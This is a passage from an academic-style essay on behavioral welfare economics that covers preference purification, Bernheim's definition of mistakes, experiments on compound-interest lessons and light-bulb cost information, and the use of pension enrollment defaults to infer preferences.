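Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the ideal itself in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In their view, many behavioral economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and try to recover those preferences by removing the errors. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. They imagine a cafeteria customer with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control,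 whose choice between cake and fruit still depends on which is displayed more prominently. He may feel more like cake when he sees it first. That isn't an error of reasoning, so removing errors would not make his choices consistent.

If they are right, an analyst can't assume that a person who contradicts herself must have made a mistake. The revision experiments avoid the crudest form of this assumption by letting people defend their inconsistencies. In 57 percent of the cases where Cornell students declined to revise, they said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a reply by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that talk of inner preferences need not describe a hidden agent. It can describe what matters most to the actual person, who can accept or dispute that description.

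Bernheim goes further in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). He argues that welfare analysis doesn't need a hidden true preference. People care about many things, and they may work out how to weigh them only when they have to choose. The context can affect the result, so a person may reach different judgments on different occasions without any of them being false. In his view, an analyst should defer to these judgments unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the remaining judgments conflict, the analyst should accept that the ranking is incomplete.

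This is a good answer to the charge that all behavioral welfare economics depends on an inner rational agent. P* in particular doesn't depend on one, since it only records which choices agree. But the answer weakens the case for favoring choices made after deliberation. If there were a true preference to find, reflection could bring people closer to it, and the analyst could favor the reconsidered choice for that reason. If people instead construct their judgments when they choose, a reconsidered choice is one more construction, influenced by a review screen, and the analyst needs some other reason to discard the first choice.

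In 46 percent of cases, students said they revised their choices because they had made a mistake when they first chose. Someone who overlooks that two even chances in a row make one chance in four has misread the gamble, and Bernheim's approach would let an analyst exclude her first choice. In another 38 percent of cases, students said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think these students had come to understand their preferences better. They may be right, but their interpretation assumes that the preferences already existed. On Bernheim's account, a student may have made two sound judgments about the same gamble, and the later one does not automatically replace the earlier.

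Deliberation is therefore more useful as evidence about misunderstanding than as a reason for exclusion in itself. Even that evidence is unreliable, because people can fail to correct a misreading, as they often did with dominance, and can revise a choice they had fully understood.

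## Investments explained in two ways: excluding choices made on a misunderstanding

To exclude choices based on a misunderstanding, an analyst needs a way to recognize them. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this is circular when choices are also the evidence for those preferences, because the analyst has to know the preferences to identify the mistakes, and has to exclude the mistakes to infer the preferences.

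Bernheim's own definition has two conditions, neither of which refers to true preferences. The first is characterization failure, meaning the person chooses based on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information she has. The second is that she would choose a different one of the available options in a setting without this failure.

Suppose a woman must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she wrongly remembers seeing bananas in the yellow box. She takes the yellow box because she likes bananas more than apples. Her choice meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if she would take the red box after looking again. If she also likes pears more than apples, the yellow box was still the right choice, even though her reason for taking it was mistaken.

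It is enough for the analyst to know that she forgot the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered them. A full model of how she chooses, which the critics of P* prefer, would also have to describe what she believed, including that she expected bananas.

The second condition makes it harder for an analyst to invent mistakes. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but orders other things out of habit. If the man doesn't choose salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to think he would be better off with it. But an analyst using this definition can't detect a mistake that someone makes in every setting, like the faulty "operating system" in Rubinstein and Salant's example.

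### Evidence of misunderstanding

American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look only to the left, although they know that cars come from the right. Nobody doubts that this is a mistake, but Bernheim wants a better reason for calling it one than that it looks stupid. A visitor might say afterwards that he thought it was safe to cross, and research on habits can explain why he looked the wrong way. The second condition is also met if he waits at the curb whenever he looks both ways and sees a car.

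An analyst can also ask factual questions before a choice, such as what the woman thinks is in each box, or test whether a person understands a concept the decision depends on. When people choose from a list, eye-tracking might show that they don't look at the lower items, and a paid quiz might show that they can't recall them.

Statements made afterwards need more care, because people can regret a choice they fully understood. If the woman opens the yellow box and says only that she wishes she had taken the apples, she may have forgotten the pears, or she may have changed her mind. If she says she thought the box contained bananas, she has identified the misunderstanding. An analyst who treats all regret as proof of a misunderstanding favors the later judgment over the earlier one without a reason.

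If people choose differently under two frames, that doesn't prove they misunderstood something in one of them. Bernheim discusses a 2009 study in which Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. The researchers treated the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistaken, but their own survey found that shoppers generally knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten the tax while shopping, or the new tags may have made them think about giving money to the government. Only forgetting would be a misunderstanding, and Bernheim concludes that the researchers assumed it without showing it.

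Giving people less information sometimes removes a misunderstanding. A gambler who thinks that tails is "due" will pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads. Bernheim suggests giving the two sides of the coin new names before each toss, without telling the gambler which name belongs to which side. The odds are the same, but the gambler can no longer apply the fallacy, so the analyst can use these bets to learn what the original ones were worth to him.

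### Valuing the same payment twice

Compound interest is a good test of the definition because many people misunderstand it and an analyst can describe the same payment without mentioning it. For example, $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent a day, compounded daily, grows to about $24, but someone who adds 60 cents a day expects $19.

*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) used such pairs to measure the harm that misunderstanding causes. Participants stated how much money now would be worth as much to them as a future payment. The simple description gave the payment itself, such as $16 in 36 days, while the complex one gave the investment that would produce it, such as $2 growing at 6 percent a day for 36 days. Participants valued ten payments under both descriptions, usually with other questions in between, and nobody told them that the descriptions matched.

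Suppose a participant values the simple version at $12 and the complex version at $5. If someone offers her the complex version for $8, she turns it down and loses $4 of value. The most she can lose is just under $7, when the price is just above $5. At prices below $5 or above $12, she makes the same decision under both descriptions and loses nothing. If she had valued the complex version at $15, she could have overpaid by up to $3.

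The absolute difference between the two valuations is therefore the largest loss she can suffer. Ambuehl and colleagues call the negative of this difference her deliberative competence, so that a higher number means better decisions. If r_s and r_c are her simple and complex valuations and all prices in the relevant range are equally likely, her expected loss is

(η/2)(r_s − r_c)²,

where η is the probability density of prices. Doubling the gap doubles the largest loss and quadruples the expected one.

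The calculation treats the simple valuation as correct, but that valuation may contain other errors. A participant may doubt that the experimenters will pay, or she may be present-biased. Suppose she acts as if payment were 90 percent likely and has a present-bias factor (β) of 0.8. If both are errors, each of her valuations is about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of what it should be, and so is the gap between them. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such errors multiply all of one person's gaps by approximately the same factor. The gap can still show which of two lessons helps her more, even if it misstates the harm in dollars. Comparing averages across people requires further assumptions, because the factor can differ from person to person.

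### Better test scores without better choices

Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to evaluate lessons on compound interest. They recruited 504 participants in 2014 and 401 in 2018 through Amazon's online labor market. The 2014 lesson was a video based on a popular investment guide. It taught the rule of 72, which is that the number of years money takes to double is about 72 divided by the annual percentage interest rate. It also included motivational material, such as a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. The 2018 lesson added six practice questions with automated feedback. Control groups had lessons on other investment topics.

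Participants then valued the payments and took a five-question test on compound interest. Each had a 75 percent chance of being paid according to one randomly chosen decision, and otherwise was paid for correct test answers. In 2014, two further groups saw versions of the video that left out either the motivational material or the rule of 72. The table gives average valuations and gaps per dollar of future payment.

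| Group | Correct test answers | Value under the complex description | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, control | 39% | 59¢ | 24.4¢ |
| 2014, full video | 68% | 73¢ | 22.9¢ |
| 2014, without motivational material | 65% | 63¢ | 22.0¢ |
| 2014, without the rule of 72 | 49% | 78¢ | 19.8¢ |
| 2018, control | 37% | 60¢ | 25.7¢ |
| 2018, video with practice and feedback | 69% | 75¢ | 18.6¢ |

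The full lessons of 2014 and 2018 were equally successful by the usual standards. Both raised test scores by about 30 percentage points and led people to put a higher value on compound interest, which people tend to underestimate. But the 2018 lesson reduced the gap by more than a quarter, while the 2014 lesson had no statistically detectable effect on it.

The 2014 video and the 2018 lesson differed in whose valuations they raised, which the averages don't show. In the control groups, about 60 percent of participants undervalued the complex version, and the rest valued it correctly or too highly. The video raised valuations generally, so it helped people who would otherwise have undervalued the complex version and harmed the rest. The lesson raised valuations only among people who would otherwise have set them too low.

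The shortened videos explain why test scores can rise without choices improving. The version without motivational material taught people almost as much as the full video but barely changed how they valued the investments. The version without the rule of 72 taught them much less but raised their valuations more. People had learned a rule for the test without using it in their decisions, and had responded mainly to the motivational material.

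This complicates using factual questions as evidence of understanding. Someone who can't answer them probably misunderstands the investment, but even correct answers don't guarantee that a person applies what she knows when she chooses. An analyst who counted the choices of everyone with a good test score would therefore include many mistaken ones.

The gap, too, reflects more than understanding. The video without the rule of 72 reduced it by 4.6 cents, more than either of the other 2014 videos did, probably because encouragement happened to push many people in the right direction. Some of the gap may also be noise, since people may give different answers when asked to value the same simple payment twice.

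The four-year gap between the 2014 and 2018 lessons and their somewhat different participants also weaken the comparison. A combined analysis still attributed the difference in results to the lessons. Practice with feedback therefore looks worthwhile, but participants' two valuations still differed by almost 19 cents per dollar afterward.

### Light bulbs and their running costs

Information can also change purchases of ordinary products. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied the choice between incandescent light bulbs and compact fluorescent bulbs, which use about a quarter of the electricity and last much longer. Governments had begun to ban incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that buyers overlooked their running costs.

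The main experiment was online, with 1,533 people from a panel designed to represent the United States. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 relative prices. Most participants did this both before and after seeing information, and one of their choices was carried out. The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. The control group read about unrelated topics such as light bulb sales.

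When the two packages had the same price, about 77 percent of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. Information raised the extra amount people would pay for it over the incandescent package by an average of $2.30. This is large compared with the usual price of either package, about $4, but small compared with the $40 saving.

Nearly a quarter of the informed group still chose incandescent bulbs at equal prices, and some would have paid much more for them. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore estimate that a ban on incandescent bulbs would harm these buyers more than it would help the uninformed, leaving aside pollution and other reasons for a ban. They calculate that a subsidy of about $3 for the fluorescent bulb would be best. An analyst who assumed that every incandescent buyer was making a mistake would have supported the ban.

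As with the investment lessons, changes in group totals can be misleading. When the bulbs' prices were nearly equal, information raised the fluorescent bulb's market share by about as much as a 94-cent price cut would have. But people who were initially almost indifferent between the bulbs at those prices raised their valuations by an average of $2.11. The figures can differ because opposite changes in valuation can offset each other in market share. If half of buyers overvalue a bulb by $2 and the other half undervalue it by $2, correcting all of them might leave its market share unchanged.

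Allcott and Taubinsky also gave information to shoppers at a large home improvement store. The information had no statistically significant effect on what they bought, and an effect of more than about 5 percentage points was unlikely. Shoppers may already have known some of it, or may have been too distracted to use it. Either way, the online result is a poor guide to how many people in a store would choose differently if told the costs.

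### Who decides which facts matter

Many of the light bulb buyers may not have known the running costs. Bernheim's definition requires a conflict with information the person has, so ignorance alone doesn't meet it. The distinction between ignorance and misunderstanding is unclear here, because participants could open a window listing each bulb's energy use in watts, but only about 19 percent did. An analyst who excludes all the uninformed choices is therefore excluding more than misunderstandings, and has to decide which missing facts the person should have had.

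The same decision arises when people forget facts. Bernheim describes a student who would buy, for up to $60, a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She recalls passing 70 percent of her recent science tests, but she actually passed 90 percent. After a reminder, she would pay up to $80. If she originally refused to buy the ticket for $70, her faulty memory cost her $10. The analyst can calculate this loss without knowing her real chance of passing.

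Bernheim adds that further questions must not reveal any other relevant fact she has got wrong. This is hard to establish. If she has also forgotten how little she studied this term, reminding her might bring the price back down to $60. An analyst who stops after the first reminder will conclude that she was underconfident, while one who gives both reminders may conclude that her original price was right.

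Some facts may matter to a person's well-being only if she learns them. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a taxpayer who pays an extra $100 and assumes that the government will waste it. The money in fact pays for flood relief, which he would gladly have supported, but he never finds out. If only his feelings count, the tax makes him worse off. If he cares about what happens to the flood victims, it may make him better off.

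Bernheim and Taubinsky would let a person's own preferences determine how much each consideration counts, but they acknowledge that it is hard to ask someone how much he values living under a false belief without correcting the belief. An analyst who relies only on informed choices has in effect decided that the facts count even if the person will never know them. That decision makes little difference for an investment, because the person eventually receives the money, but it matters more when a policy leaves people's beliefs unchanged.

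### Information that also persuades

The clearest sign of persuasion in the investment experiments is that the 2018 lesson raised valuations of the simply described investments by 7 to 8 cents per dollar. Nobody needs to understand compound interest to value "$16 in 36 days", so a lesson that only improved understanding should not have changed these valuations. The lesson may have made people pay more attention to the future in general.

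Ambuehl and colleagues correct for this by dividing each gap by the simple valuation. By this measure, the average gap in 2018 falls from 37.5 percent of the simple valuation to 25.5 percent, so the lesson still looks useful. But the correction assumes that the lesson didn't change what people would want if they made no errors. Participants understood the payment both times, yet the simple valuations from before and after the lesson can't both be the right standard for judging the complex ones.

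Allcott and Taubinsky's estimates require a similar assumption, that their information influenced buyers only by correcting false beliefs and drawing attention to running costs. They call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. To test it, they also told some participants about disadvantages of fluorescent bulbs, including the mercury they contain and their slow warm-up. The information's effect was not statistically different for these participants, which makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the experimenters.

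Even so, the experimenters had to choose how to present the costs. A saving of $40 over eight years is also a saving of $5 a year. Both statements are accurate, but a buyer might find the first more persuasive. If so, the information criterion would exclude the choice she made without either figure, but it wouldn't determine which of the two informed choices to follow.

### Why informed choices can still conflict

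Informed choices can conflict because accurate descriptions can draw attention to different things. In Bernheim's example, a person values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, and the analyst has no reason to exclude any of these choices. The analyst can still conclude that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

An analyst who insists on a complete ranking has a reason to keep looking for mistakes until the choices no longer conflict. P* does not require a complete ranking, so an analyst who uses it can limit exclusions to choices for which there is good evidence of misunderstanding.

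In this example, a woman chooses among $24 in fifteen days, $20 in fifteen days and $17 today. The first frame describes the $24 payment as $10 invested at 6 percent a day, and she mistakenly thinks it will pay $19. The second frame lists all the amounts and dates. The third adds a calendar that marks each day of waiting.

| Options available | Compound interest | Amounts and dates | Amounts, dates and calendar |
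|---|---|---|---|
| $24 later, $20 later | $20 later | $24 later | $24 later |
| $24 later, $17 today | $17 today | $24 later | $24 later |
| $20 later, $17 today | $20 later | $20 later | $17 today |
| All three | $20 later | $24 later | $24 later |

If the analyst counts all three frames, P* ranks none of the pairs, and all three payments are welfare optima. Suppose the chooser fails a test on compound interest and says she expected the investment to pay $19. The analyst can then exclude the first frame, because the chooser misread the investment there and chose differently once she understood it. With that frame excluded, P* ranks $24 later above both other payments, so it is the only optimum of the three.

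The choice between $20 later and $17 today is still unresolved. She understands both payments whether or not she sees the calendar, which gives her no new information but may make the wait feel longer. If the $24 payment is no longer available, the analyst can't recommend either of the others without a further reason to prefer one frame, such as evidence that it influences her less.

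## Pension enrollment under different defaults: the search for a neutral frame

An analyst who finds no misunderstanding might still favor one frame because it is neutral, meaning it does not push the chooser toward any option. Workplace pensions are a natural place to look for such a frame, because employers can offer new employees the same yes-or-no choice in two ways. Under opt-in, an employee stays out of the plan unless she asks to join. Under opt-out, the employer enrolls her unless she asks to leave. The default is the outcome she gets by doing nothing.

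In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm switched its pension enrollment from opt-in to opt-out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea first studied the change in 2001, and Goldin and Reck reanalyzed the data in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020). The employer's contributions followed the same rules under both defaults, but 49.1 percent of new employees joined under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out.

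Defaults also matter when there is less money at stake and the decision is simpler. In 2013 Germany switched public pension enrollment from opt-in to opt-out for new "mini-jobs", which paid at most €450 a month. Enrolling cost a worker earning €450 only €17.50 a month, and she could join or leave with a one-page form. About 6 percent had enrolled under opt-in. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, estimate that the new default raised enrollment by 23 percentage points in the first month of a job.

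Neither default is obviously free of distortion. Under opt-in, an employee who wants a pension can miss out by forgetting to enroll, even though this default may look neutral because it leaves wages alone. Forgetfulness can also leave an employee who needs the cash with a pension under opt-out. Someone could defend opt-out on the grounds that joining is a good deal when the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, as this firm did up to a limit. But that is an argument that opt-out is good for employees, not that it leaves their choices undistorted.

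Employees could also take a default as advice, so that it gives them information as well as a frame. Goldin and Reck doubt that this explains much at the American firm, which enrolled new employees at 3 percent of salary. If employees had seen that rate as a recommendation, those hired earlier might have moved their own contributions toward it, but they didn't.

### Finding the people the default does not move

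If neither frame is neutral, an analyst can look for consistent choosers, the people who would choose the same way in both. But each new employee decides under only one default, so the analyst can't observe what she would have done under the other. P* is also hard to use here because it compares one person's choices across frames.

Goldin and Reck get around this by comparing groups. An employee must belong to one of four types:

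| Type | Under opt-in | Under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Always enrolls | Enrolls | Enrolls |
| Never enrolls | Stays out | Stays out |
| Follows the default | Stays out | Enrolls |
| Defies the default | Enrolls | Stays out |

The method needs four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which outcome an employee prefers.
- The employees who face one default are like those who face the other, as they would be if the employer assigned defaults at random.
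- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- Nobody defies the default, so it only ever pulls people toward itself.

Suppose that 50 percent of employees enroll under opt-in and 90 percent under opt-out. With no defiers, the 50 percent who enroll under opt-in would enroll under either default, and the 10 percent who decline under opt-out would decline under either. The remaining 40 percent follow the default. So 60 percent choose consistently, and 50/60, or about 83 percent, of those prefer enrolling.

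In general, if E_in and E_out are the two enrollment rates,

share consistent = E_in + (1 − E_out)

share of the consistent who prefer enrolling = E_in / (E_in + 1 − E_out).

The calculation makes no assumption about the followers' preferences. If none of them prefers enrolling, the share of the whole population that prefers it is 50 percent. If all of them do, it is 90 percent. The data cannot narrow this range further, so this is a simple case of partial identification.

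The formula's accuracy depends on the assumption about defiers. Suppose 5 percent of employees always reject the default because they dislike being told what to do. They enroll under opt-in, so only 45 percent of employees always enroll. They decline under opt-out, so only 5 percent never enroll. The true share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolling is then 45/50 = 90 percent, and the formula's 83 percent is too low. Defiers add equal numbers to both groups that the formula counts, so they always move its answer toward one half. If any number of defiers is possible, the range for the whole population widens to between 40 and 100 percent.

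### What to assume about the followers

An employer choosing a default mainly needs to know the preferences of employees who follow whichever default is set, because those who choose consistently end up with the same outcome under either one. There are several ways to infer the followers' preferences, but each requires an assumption that enrollment rates cannot confirm.

The easiest assumption is that followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers, which implies that 83 percent of the whole population wants a pension. A weaker assumption is that followers are no more likely than consistent choosers to want one, which puts the population share between 50 and 83 percent.

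A third approach compares followers only with consistent choosers who are similar in characteristics such as age and pay. This works if, within each group, following the default is unrelated to preferences. That assumption is plausible if following the default is a fixed trait, like being bad at paperwork, but less so if people decide whether filling in the form is worth the effort. Someone who badly wants a pension will fill it in, while someone who barely cares will leave things as they are. Followers will therefore tend to have mild preferences, and could be more evenly divided than consistent choosers over whether to enroll.

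Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how easily people can resist the default. Suppose a simpler form raises opt-in enrollment from 50 to 54 percent and lowers opt-out enrollment from 90 to 74 percent. Now 54 percent enroll under either default and 26 percent enroll under neither, so the share who choose consistently rises from 60 to 80 percent. Of the 20 percent who have become consistent, only a fifth want a pension, compared with 83 percent of those who were consistent before. Applying the 83 percent figure to them would have greatly overstated how many wanted one. The possible range for the share of the whole population that wants a pension narrows to between 54 and 74 percent. The method requires that the new form changes only how readily people act on their preferences, and that it makes nobody more dependent on the default.

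Goldin and Reck didn't have such an experiment for the American firm, but they worked out the results under the other assumptions. Their formula implies that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of those preferred enrolling. The table shows what each assumption implies about the remaining employees.

| Assumption | Followers who prefer enrolling | All employees who prefer enrolling |
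|---|---|---|
| None about followers, and defiers may exist | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| None about followers, but no defiers | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Followers are no keener than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Followers are like consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Followers are like consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within these groups, followers are those with less at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

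The evidence favors the rows in which followers are less keen to enroll than consistent choosers. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers wanted to enroll, and pay explains much of this. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. It would be odd for this relationship to hold between groups but reverse within them. A majority therefore probably prefers enrolling, though its size depends on the assumption about followers.

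The 77.7 percent figure depends on treating consistent choices as correct, so an employee who always declines because she can't resist spending the money now would count as preferring not to enroll. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent choosers declined, and present bias is one possible reason. A less worrying one is that employees kept the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years. Goldin and Reck found that groups with a stronger preference for enrolling were much more likely to still be at the firm two years later. This makes it more likely that employees had good reasons for declining, but it doesn't rule out present bias, since young and low-paid workers might both leave sooner and save too little.

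### Workers who faced both defaults

The German reform allows a rough check, because many people started one mini-job before it and another afterwards. With enrollment rates of 6 and 29 percent, the formula implies that 77 percent of workers were consistent, of whom only 8 percent preferred enrolling. About 71 percent of all workers would not enroll under either default, and 23 percent would follow the default.

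Among workers whom Bucher-Koenen and colleagues observed under both regimes, 63 percent never enrolled and 17 percent always followed the default. These figures are reasonably close to the formula's. The share of followers is smaller than the formula's, which makes sense because these workers had all held at least two mini-jobs and the default mattered less to experienced workers. The other 20 percent are harder to explain because the formula leaves only 6 percent who always enroll. Some of these workers may have changed their minds between jobs for reasons unrelated to the default.

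The German data also show why it is risky to infer that people are content with a default because they don't reject it. About half of those enrolled after the reform were short of cash. A low-return pension they couldn't draw on was probably a poor use of their wages, yet they were not significantly more likely to opt out than others. Netspar's *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* reports a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where people for whom a default might be unsuitable chose it just as often as others.

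About a quarter of the workers surveyed were wrong about whether they were enrolled, and the default affected them almost twice as much as it affected the others. An analyst could exclude their choices as characterization failures. But some thought they were enrolled when they weren't, and others thought the reverse, so the analyst has reason to exclude these workers' choices under either default but no reason to trust one default over the other.

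Different defaults can also affect different people. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (de Bresser and Knoef, 2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment in which respondents could keep their pension contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. But the suspension default had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people.

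An analyst can't study the people who follow one default and assume that a different default would influence similar people. The effect on saving also depends on what each person would otherwise have done. A default of a three-year suspension reduces the saving of someone who would have left their contributions unchanged, but increases the saving of someone who would have suspended them for five years.

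### Whether followers have a preference to find

All the estimates for followers assume that each of them prefers either enrolling or not, and that the default hides which. Bernheim's doubt about hidden true preferences applies here too. If a follower weighs spending money now against security later only when she has to decide, she may have no preference beyond what she chooses under each default, in which case neither 56 nor 71 percent could be correct.

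Goldin and Reck say that an analyst who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences that matter for welfare should use only the consistent choosers' preferences. But the employer is then choosing a default based on evidence from people whose enrollment doesn't depend on it. The same objection can be made to discarding inconsistent raters of chatbot answers, the subject of the next section.

The doubt is more convincing for some followers than for others. A worker who spends an evening weighing the pension under each default and reaches different conclusions may well have no settled preference. But many followers probably never considered the question. If a worker forgot the form, we can infer little from her inaction about whether she would have a stable view if she thought about it.

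### Letting the conflict stand

Bernheim instead keeps the conflicting choices and accepts a range of answers. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) applied this approach to the main kind of American workplace pension in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*. Employees in these plans choose how much to contribute as well as whether to enroll. The researchers compared several explanations of default effects, including the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring on the default contribution rate.

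A simplified example shows how the domain affects the result when people procrastinate. A worker's default contribution is 3 percent of salary, and a contribution of 6 percent would be worth $300 more to her. When switching means filling in a form today, she acts as if the form would cost her $1,000, so she stays at 3 percent. If she could commit a month ahead to filling it in, she would act as if the cost were $20.

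| Choices admitted | Value of making 6 percent the default | Value of making her fill in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Only those made on the day | $300 | −$700 |
| Only those made a month ahead | $300 | $280 |
| Both | $300 | Between −$700 and $280 |

If the default is changed, she doesn't have to fill in the form, so she gains $300 however the analyst values her effort. Making her fill in the form could help or harm her, and the analyst can determine which only by excluding one of the two kinds of choice.

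The real calculation is harder because no single default suits every worker, but the pattern is similar. Bernheim and colleagues show that the best default, the size of the gains and the amount of ambiguity all depend on how behavior is explained and which choices count. They still find fairly robust reasons for setting the default either at the highest contribution the employer will match or, contrary to common wisdom, at zero. An analyst can evidently give useful advice without resolving every conflict. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when the policy makes people decide for themselves.

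### Whether the cost of opting out is real

The $1,000 in the example might be a real burden, such as hours of worrying about money, in which case it is part of what she gets when she opts out. Or it might only describe how reluctant she is to act, in which case it belongs to the frame. Goldin and Reck work out the consequences of each interpretation in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020), a draft of an article they published in 2022.

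They write γ for the cost that would explain a person's behavior, which they call the as-if cost. She opts out of the default d in favor of her preferred option x* only if

u(x*) − u(d) > γ.

Her welfare if she opts out is u(x*) − πγ, where π is the share of the as-if cost γ that is real. π is 0 if she dreads a form that would be painless, and 1 if she has judged the effort correctly. Her choices reveal γ but not π, because π doesn't affect what she chooses.

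The employer could also require everyone to choose. If π is 0, this is the best possible policy, since everyone gets what she prefers and nobody bears a real cost. If π is 1, it is worse than any default, because workers who would have stayed with a default have shown that changing was not worth the effort to them, and the employer makes them change anyway. The worker in the example gains $300 in the first case and loses $700 in the second. Goldin and Reck prove that, apart from special cases such as everyone wanting the same option, requiring a choice is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough.

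They then estimated the costs at one of the firms that Bernheim and colleagues had studied, where the employer matched half of contributions up to 6 percent of salary. On average, employees behaved as if opting out cost about $2,028 for someone earning the median salary of $40,000. A 6 percent default was the best of those from 0 to 15 percent, whatever the value of π, because so many employees wanted to contribute exactly enough to earn the full match.

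When the employer could also require a choice, the best policy depended on whether π was above or below 0.08, which corresponds to a real cost of about $162. At the median wage of $19 an hour, that is more than eight hours of work. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, although choosing a contribution takes longer. Goldin and Reck therefore suspect that the real cost is below the threshold and that requiring a choice would be best.

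The case for a required choice is weaker than this suggests, because it can cost employees much more than the default can. Compared with an ideal in which everyone gets her preferred contribution without effort, the 6 percent default costs employees between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of salary, whatever π is. A required choice costs nothing if π is 0, but 4.4 percent of salary if π is 1, or about $1,760 at the median salary. If every value of π is equally likely, the expected losses are 0.4 percent with the default and 2.3 percent with a required choice. An employer with only a rough idea of π might sensibly prefer the default.

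### Whether a required choice is neutral

A required choice might still be the best source of evidence, even if it is a risky policy, because it has no default for people to follow. In the earlier example, suppose that 70 percent enroll when they have to say yes or no. If the consistent choosers choose as before, 50 points come from people who always enroll and the other 20 come from the followers, which means half of the followers chose a pension. The range of 50 to 90 percent then narrows to 70 percent, provided there is a reason to privilege the required choice over the other frames.

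Removing the default removes only one influence on the choice. The form still has to list one answer first, describe the pension in some way and set a deadline. Netspar found that people choosing online tended to take options that were prefilled and options that were shown first. The timing of a required choice can also affect the answer. An employee who is short of money in her first week may decline for that reason, and present bias can affect her as much when she ticks "no" as when she ignores a form.

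If employees save too little even when they choose actively, a default can protect some of them from their own decisions. In Goldin and Reck's model, requiring employees to choose stops being the best policy once average saving falls about 7 percent short of the right amount, even if opting out has no real cost.

Having to choose can also be unpleasant in itself, as it is for Norma, the reluctant sharer in Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's example. A new employee who must choose whether to join a pension might similarly feel irresponsible ticking "no" and so tick "yes", though she would be relieved if her employer had left the money in her wages. Her choice would be clear and deliberate, but it would partly reflect her wish not to be the kind of person who refuses. Under opt-in, she could stay out without refusing.

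The delegation test assigns the effort and guilt of choosing to the frame, but the employee still experiences them, so a planner deciding whether to make her choose should count them. An analyst asking only which outcome would leave her better off should set them aside. A required choice can reflect both her preference between outcomes and her feelings about choosing, and separating them would take more evidence about those feelings.

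### Lists and ballots, where every order may distort

An employer can do without a default, but a menu or a ballot has to list its options in some order. The usual remedy is to vary the order, so that each of two candidates, for example, is first on half of the ballots. This is fair to the candidates, but it splits the votes of people who follow the order equally and doesn't reveal which candidate they would prefer.

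Goldin and Reck point out that leaving out inconsistent choosers can change a result. Suppose a referendum needs two-thirds of the vote, and 60 percent of voters support it under one wording of the question and 72 percent under another. If officials give each wording to half of the voters at random, support is 66 percent and the measure fails. But by the formula for consistent choosers, 60 percent of voters would vote yes under both wordings and 28 percent would vote no under both. Among these consistent voters, support is 60/88, or 68 percent, which is enough to pass. The other 12 percent split evenly when wordings are assigned at random, which pulls total support toward one half. Goldin and Reck suggest that the consistent voters may be the best guide in such a case. That would mean ignoring about one voter in eight, which is harder to defend in an election than in a study of pensions.

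Rubinstein and Salant would use a model of how people read lists. In one of the two processes they analyze in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, a person goes down the list and takes the first option that is good enough. If nothing is good enough, she compares all the options and takes the best. Suppose the café customer likes apple cake best, then cheesecake, then fruit salad, and only the cakes are good enough for her. She orders whichever cake comes first on the menu, even if fruit salad is listed above it.

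An analyst who knows that she chooses in this way can infer from a single menu that she prefers cheesecake to fruit salad, if she passes over the fruit salad for a cheesecake further down. But if she takes a cheesecake listed above the apple cake, the analyst can infer nothing about how she ranks the two cakes, and P* applied to that menu alone would wrongly rank the cheesecake higher. When the domain includes both orders, P* and the model both rank the two cakes above fruit salad, and neither ranks one cake above the other.

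No menu order is neutral for this customer. She chooses her favorite, apple cake, only if it comes before cheesecake, and an analyst would already have to know her preference to pick that menu. The model therefore includes a preference for apple cake that her choices from lists can never reveal.

Bernheim replies that if she really has this preference, there must be some undistorted setting in which she would act on it. If there is none, the preference is an artifact of the model. Anyone who claims to know what she prefers should indeed be able to describe the conditions in which she would choose it. Those conditions need not exist in any café or be free of every influence. It may be enough that she compares the two cakes and understands what each is like.

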